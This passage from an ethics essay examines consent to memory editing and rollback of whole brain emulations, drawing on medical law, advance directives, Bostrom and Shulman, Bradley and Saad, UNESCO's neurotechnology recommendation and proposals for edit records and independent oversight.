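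Bradley and Saad made the story extreme on purpose and don't offer it as a prediction. It doesn't show that every memory change is wrong, because OpenMind acts mainly for its own purposes and Emma knows about very little of what it does. It would be different if an editor softened Hannah's grief at her request.

### Consent that the company has arranged

Bradley and Saad see several problems with OpenMind simply making Emma agree to the treatment. The process that produces her consent has to begin before she has consented to anything. Her consent has to be informed, but the company's method depends on deceiving her. Because the treatment would normally be very harmful and is mainly for other people's benefit, they think the evidence of consent should be especially strong, as it is when someone offers a kidney to a stranger. Finally, her mind changes so much during the process that agreement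 at one stage doesn't show that she would agree at the next.

A designer might avoid some of these obstacles by creating a mind that wants its treatment from the start. Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza imagine Sun Probe, a conscious spacecraft that joyfully dives into the Sun because its makers gave it that wish. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) hold that giving an AI specific motivations is not generally wrong, but warn that informed consent is not a reliable safeguard if someone has engineered it. They think developers should try not to build minds that will probably be unhappy, even if those minds would be glad to exist.

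Sun Probe is a poor guide to Hannah's case because it had no earlier wishes for its makers to override. An emulation of a particular person starts with that person's values, so an operator who wanted Hannah to welcome rollback would have to replace those values.

### Consent before the scan

The volunteers in Bradley and Saad's story agreed to have their brains scanned. Their consent did not settle what OpenMind could do to Emma, who was not any one of them.

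Hannah's case is simpler, because only one woman had her brain scanned. The consent form she signed before the scan cannot override the emulation's refusal, whether or not the emulation is the same person. If it is the same person, the form is her own earlier decision, and patients can withdraw their consent. If it is a new person, the form binds her no more than a mother's promise to donate her unborn child's kidney would bind the child.

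The form is still good evidence of what Hannah valued before anyone could edit her. That would matter most if the emulation could no longer speak for herself. But it would go out of date, since a woman who signs at 40 cannot know what she will care about after 300 years as software.

### Consent from the emulation

Hannah's own present consent is better. In England and Wales, a patient has the capacity to make a decision if she can understand the relevant information, remember it long enough to decide, weigh it and communicate her choice. Grief doesn't usually prevent any of this.

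It would be harder to make sure that Hannah was informed and free to refuse. An editor could not confidently tell her the risks, because edits to language models often disturb unrelated facts or leave the deleted ones recoverable. An honest editor would have to tell her that the first such edits were experiments. She would also depend on the operator for the computer she runs on. The operator could threaten to slow her down, or make her feel worse just before asking for her consent.

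Rollback would allow a less obvious kind of pressure. Suppose Hannah refuses, and the operator restores her to the moment before the question and asks again in different words. She doesn't remember refusing. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, 50 attempts give a 92% chance of at least one yes. The operator would then have a genuine recording of her agreeing, without having threatened her or lied to her. A record of consent is therefore weak evidence unless it includes every refusal, including refusals by her copies.

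### Consent from a copy or a guardian

A copy of Hannah made this morning has no more right to consent to the edit for her than one twin has to consent to the other's operation. The copy knows Hannah's mind better than any relative could, but she won't have to live with the edit. Asking many copies wouldn't help, because the operator could make more copies of whichever one said yes.

If Hannah can't decide, an unedited copy of her might act as an adviser, explaining which memories matter to her and why. But if Hannah is a welfare subject, the copy would be one too, and somebody would have to decide what happened to the copy afterwards.

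Doctors turn to a guardian or a court when a patient can't decide. Depending on the country, the guardian has to choose what the patient would have wanted or what is best for her. An emulation's guardian should not be the operator, who may profit from the edit. Bradley and Saad consider a welfare officer who would defend Emma's interests inside OpenMind. They think this might be necessary but would give her far less than a say in the laws and politics that govern her life. The company could also easily replace an officer on its payroll.

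### Approval after the edit

Hannah's approval of an edit afterwards is evidence that it was good for her only if she would have been less likely to approve of a bad one. Suppose an outsider thinks a secret edit is equally likely to have been good or bad for her. Suppose also that she would approve of 99% of good edits and 95% of bad ones, because the editor adjusts her feelings about the result. Her approval then raises the chance that the edit was good from 50% to only 51%.

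Approval given after a memory edit would not be consent, even if it were reliable, because consent gives a person the power to stop something before it happens. If later approval were enough, an editor could make any change permissible by also making the emulated mind like it.

Medicine has a respectable version of this argument. Some psychiatric patients who were treated against their will are grateful once they recover, and in 1975 the American psychiatrist Alan Stone based his "thank-you theory" of compulsory treatment on such cases. A recovered patient's gratitude deserves some weight because she usually remembers being ill and why she objected, but after the edit Hannah might not remember her grief or that she had objected.

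Someone could make the test fairer by telling Hannah what the editor removed, playing her a recording of her earlier refusal and asking again. Her answer would be more informative, unless the editor had also made her more agreeable. The operator could also restore a snapshot from before the edit and ask the restored Hannah what she thinks of her edited life. She would still have her grief, so she would not be neutral, but she is the person whose permission the editor needed.

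### Advance directives

In an advance directive, a person who can still make decisions states how others should treat them when they no longer can. Hannah might write that an editor may weaken her memory of the hospital if grief ever leaves her unable to look after herself for six months.

A directive written before an edit partly avoids the problem of manufactured approval, because that edit cannot have produced it, though an earlier one could have. The safest directive would therefore be one that Hannah wrote before the scan or soon after she first woke as an emulation, and that someone other than the operator keeps. That person should also check why the directive has come into force, because the operator could bring about the condition that triggers it.

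A directive can also conflict with what the person wants later. In 1993 the philosopher Ronald Dworkin discussed Margo, a woman with dementia who seemed very happy. He imagined that, before she became ill, she had asked doctors not to treat any other life-threatening illness if she developed dementia. Dworkin thought they should follow her instructions, which expressed how she wanted her life as a whole to go. The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser replied that Margo might no longer share those concerns, and that her present interests should count.

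Under English law, a valid advance decision can refuse a treatment but cannot oblige doctors to give one, and patients who still have capacity can change their minds. The same rule would suit emulations. Hannah's directive against memory edits would bind the operator, but her directive in favour of one would lapse if she refused it while still able to decide. She would be less able to commit her future self to treatment, but operators would have much less opportunity to exploit consent she had given earlier.

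Sotala and Valpola ask whether a merged mind has to honour contracts that its parts signed before the merger. If the Lisbon copy refused all memory edits and the Oslo copy authorised them, the merged person might remember signing both documents. The operator should then follow the refusal until the merged person makes a new decision.

### Copies willing to be tested and deleted

Some emulations might agree to almost anything without being edited to do so. Shulman's *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010) describes groups of related emulations whose members will sacrifice themselves for shared aims. Some might accept Parfit's view of survival and regard deletion, followed by a restart from last night's copy, as no worse than forgetting a night out. Others might believe deletion is death but accept it as a soldier might, knowing that another copy would carry on their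 projects.

If emulations were willing to have copies of themselves deleted, difficult memory changes could become feasible. An operator could try slightly different versions of an edit on thousands of copies, keep the copy that turned out best and delete the rest. Shulman expects most experimental changes to brain software to leave emulations cognitively impaired or mentally ill, so the method depends on being able to delete the failed copies. Sotala and Valpola think the same approach could solve many of the technical problems of merging minds.

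If these emulations held their views before anyone edited them, their consent is far more credible than Emma's. But an edit that goes wrong leaves a damaged copy in distress. That copy may not be the person who agreed to the edit, and it may be unable to withdraw. The Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's code for research on people, gives participants the right to leave a study at any time. To respect that right, an operator would have to stop when a copy showed distress, even if the copy could not ask to leave.

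Shulman also expects competition to favour willing emulations. In an unregulated market, people keep making copies until wages barely cover the cost of running them. Even a modest advantage in productivity then lets one lineage outbid another for computers. Suppose two groups start at the same size, one willing to be tested and deleted and the other not, and the willing group grows 10% faster each month. After five years, the willing group makes up more than 99% of the total, even though nobody was forced to consent.

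Emulations might also shape their own descendants. In Shulman's example, someone who is about to be copied into B and C, and who cares equally about both, has reason to make them care equally about each other, even if she has never cared about anyone else's copies. A willingness to be deleted for a sibling copy could therefore spread through deliberate changes as well as through competition.

These predictions assume that emulations are cheap and the market is free, and regulation could change both. Shulman doubts that one country could maintain such regulation alone, because he thinks an emulation economy might double every few weeks and quickly give less restrictive countries a military advantage. Bostrom and Shulman warn that an unusually compliant mind could copy itself into an enormous exploited underclass. Asking each copy for consent would not prevent this, since every copy would say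 yes. Laws would also have to limit what anyone could ask a copy to accept.

### Is forced merging murder?

Sotala and Valpola ask whether merging minds without their consent would be equivalent to murder. If Albert and Bob become one person, "Albob", some theories of identity imply that Albob is both of them. Others imply that he is a new person and that Albert and Bob no longer exist, in which case forcing them to merge would be much like killing two people.

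Forcing Albert and Bob to merge into Albob would be a serious wrong even if both men survived. Albob could have access to all their secrets, including those that other people had confided to only one of them. Sotala and Valpola add that merging might produce preferences that neither man had before. The loss would probably be small for two copies of Hannah who had been apart for an hour, but it could be enormous for copies who had spent ten years apart and married different people. A law could require consent from both parties in every case without deciding whether a forced merger is a death.

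### Changes without consent

It may be impossible to obtain an emulation's consent in time, for example if it wakes from a faulty scan terrified and unable to understand a question. Anders Sandberg told Live Science that early scans might produce brain-damaged emulations, which people would have a duty to care for. He thought it might be wrong to switch them off, and was unsure whether researchers could store them while trying to make a better version. *From Structure to Self* (Koene, 2025) also lists discarding imperfect emulations among the main ethical problems in developing a working one.

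Doctors may treat an unconscious or severely confused patient without consent if waiting would seriously endanger the patient's life or health. They should do no more than the emergency requires, avoid anything they know the patient has validly refused, and ask for consent once the patient can give it.

Unlike a doctor, an operator can pause an emulation, which stops its suffering and any danger it poses and gives a guardian time to think. An emergency would therefore rarely justify an immediate memory edit. Pausing would need a time limit and outside review, however, because an emulation that is never restarted loses its future just as a deleted one does.

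If a pause is not enough, the law on psychiatric treatment offers a useful scale. The Mental Health Act 1983 for England and Wales, as originally passed, let doctors give detained patients some urgent treatments without the usual safeguards:

| Purpose of the urgent treatment | Could it be irreversible? | Could it be hazardous? |
|---|---|---|
| To save the patient's life | Yes | Yes |
| To prevent serious deterioration | No | Yes |
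| To relieve serious suffering | No | No |
| To stop violence or danger, with the least interference necessary | No | No |

Outside emergencies, the Act required both consent and an independent second opinion for surgery that destroys brain tissue. Erasing a memory without saving a copy is closer to such surgery than to giving a sedative. By analogy, an operator could temporarily suppress a memory causing an emulation's terror, as long as the original synaptic strengths were saved. Permanent erasure would have to wait for consent, unless nothing else could save the emulation's life.

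Danger to others could also justify some treatment. In 1990 the US Supreme Court ruled that a state may give antipsychotic drugs to a seriously mentally ill prisoner against his will if he is dangerous and the treatment is in his medical interest. The medical-interest condition would rule out much of what an operator might want to do, such as deleting an employee's memory of company fraud to protect the company.

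A harder case is an emulated biologist who has discovered how to make a dangerous virus but has threatened nobody. Governments rely on secrecy laws when human biologists make such discoveries, rather than making them forget, and an operator could also restrict what the emulation sends out. Bradley and Saad compare destroying an emulation merely for having dangerous abilities to assassinating innocent scientists. Removing the memory of one discovery would be much less severe, but it would still punish someone for what she knew. The biologist might well agree to a rollback of an hour if someone explained the danger, so the operator should ask her first.

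Testing a repair on copies of a disturbed emulation would count as research as well as treatment. If a study is unlikely to benefit people who cannot consent, the Declaration of Helsinki allows researchers to include them only if the risk and burden are minimal and the study could not be done with people who can consent. Repeatedly waking copies in terror to see which edit works would break this rule.

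### What the law protects

Some laws already protect the mind. The Charter of Fundamental Rights of the European Union gives everyone a right to respect for their physical and mental integrity. It binds EU institutions, and member states when they apply EU law. Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity and information drawn from it. In 2023, Chile's Supreme Court ordered the company Emotiv to delete brain data it had collected from a former senator.

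Whether such laws cover an emulation depends on whether it is legally a person, which no court has had to decide. After a destructive scan, the biological person would be legally dead, and the emulation might be only the operator's property. Gizmodo's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?* warns that without suitable rules, people might regard a successful human emulation as a non-entity. The EU's main privacy law does not apply to dead people's data, so Hannah might have no right to see the files that make up her own mind.

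The 194 member states of UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, adopted the Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology in November 2025. According to UN News' *Mind over machine* (2025), one of the Recommendation's aims is to keep people in control of their own minds and bodies. It rejects both open and implicit pressure to use neurotechnology. Workers should have to opt in, and be able to opt out at any time.

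The Recommendation is not legally binding, but it addresses companies and research organisations as well as governments, according to Inside Privacy's *UNESCO Adopts First Global Framework on Neurotechnology Ethics*. It defines neurotechnology as devices, systems and procedures that interact with the human nervous system. A brain scan would probably qualify, and the data it produced might too. UNESCO wants countries to require an explicit opt-in or another legal basis before anyone collects, modifies or shares neural data, except in life-threatening medical emergencies. On a generous reading, editing an emulation's synapses is modifying neural data. But then the permission that counted would be the biological Hannah's, whom the scan had killed, and not the emulation's, though it is the emulation's memories that would change.

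The *Ethics Framework* of the Carboncopies Foundation, a non-profit organisation that promotes brain emulation, covers personal identity, moral status, fair access, and safety and oversight. Its summary raises the question of who is responsible for an emulated mind's well-being, but sets no rules for editing memories or obtaining consent. The framework does not bind companies that build emulations. The foundation calls it a living document, open to public comment, and also invites people to register ethical concerns through a form described in *Ethics of Whole Brain Emulation*.

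### Mutual consent for emotional memory

In *The Echo Amplifies the Knowledge*, Glover (2026) recorded emotion-related patterns in a small language model's internal activity and partly restored them when the model met a similar situation. In one test, the model had to choose between a safe path and a dangerous one. It chose well 52% of the time when given a written account of what had happened on each path, and 80% of the time when Glover also restored the emotion-related patterns. However, at the strength required for this improvement, about half of the model's responses went off topic.

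Glover proposes four principles for using such memories:

- The human and the AI must both opt in.
- Either of them can switch the memory off at any time, without giving a reason.
- The system must be able to weaken or delete emotional memories that become harmful.
- The human must know which emotional states the system keeps and how they affect its behaviour.

Glover's principles are a non-binding proposal for language models and would need changes to suit an emulation. Requiring both sides to opt in is a good start, but a model's agreement may only reflect what its developers trained it to say. If either side could switch off emotional memory, the operator could remove the feeling from all Hannah's memories without asking her. The principles also give only the human a right to know what the system stores. Hannah would need that right too, and a veto over the removal of stored information.

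| | Binding? | Does it cover an emulation? |
|---|---|---|
| EU right to mental integrity | Yes, within EU law | Undecided |
| Chile's constitutional protection | Yes, in Chile | Undecided |
| UNESCO's Recommendation | No | Probably the scan, but not clearly the emulation |
| Carboncopies' framework | No | Yes, but without rules on memory edits |
| Glover's principles | No | No, they concern language models |

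### Snapshots, records and a way out

An operator who saved a snapshot before every edit could reverse a mistake. Bostrom and Shulman suggest preserving the states of early AIs so that society can compensate them later, once it is safe to do so. Society could do the same for emulations that have been wronged. Bradley and Saad are less enthusiastic about backups. They ask when a company should make them and what would stop it from eventually destroying them, and they point out that backups reduce wrongful destruction by increasing wrongful creation. A snapshot also preserves the memory that the person wanted to erase, and a thief could run the snapshot and wake someone who had never agreed to it. Several independent parties could each hold part of the key needed to open the snapshot, so that the operator could not restore or delete it alone.

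An edit record would help only if the person knew about it. Hannah might not want to read a description of the memory she had asked to lose. The record could therefore show that an edit took place, who requested it and who approved it, with the details sealed until she asked for them. Someone outside the company should hold the record and remind her of it from time to time, because the operator could delete her memory of it.

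Secret edits would be difficult to detect, since ordinary experience also changes synapses. But if the operator had to log everything that reached the emulation's senses, along with any random numbers the program used, an inspector could restart an old snapshot with the same inputs. Without an edit, an exactly repeatable program should end in the same state as the original run. A difference would show that something outside the log had changed the emulation. However, a full check might make another copy of the emulation live through the whole period, including anything painful in it. Checking short, randomly chosen stretches would reduce how much the copy relives but might miss an edit.

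Inspections would also threaten her privacy. Bostrom and Shulman suggest using a digital inspector that reports whether it has found a crime and then discards its memory of everything else. Because this safeguard against memory erasure would erase some of the inspector's own memories, the inspector would need the same protection as Hannah. It would have to agree beforehand and be free to refuse.

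Bradley and Saad propose legal protection for AI systems that merit moral consideration, and taxes on treatment that would be wrong if the system has interests. The tax could rise with the strength of the evidence that the system has interests and with the severity of the treatment. This would discourage companies from using rollback as a cheap way to keep workers fresh. However, a company that profited enough could pay the tax and continue, so the worst treatment would need a ban.

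*Sims and Vulnerability* argues that protecting emulations depends more on the design of institutions than on individual ethics, and that several competing institutions would protect them better than one central authority. If Hannah could move to another host, her operator would have a reason to treat her well. Hosts that compete for residents have different incentives from employers that compete for cheap labour, so this does not necessarily conflict with Shulman's fear of competition. For the move to protect her, the old host would have to hand over her complete state and give up the right to run any copy it kept. She would also have to want to leave, and an operator could edit that wish away. An outside body should therefore record her wishes before any edit and check periodically whether she still has a real chance to leave.
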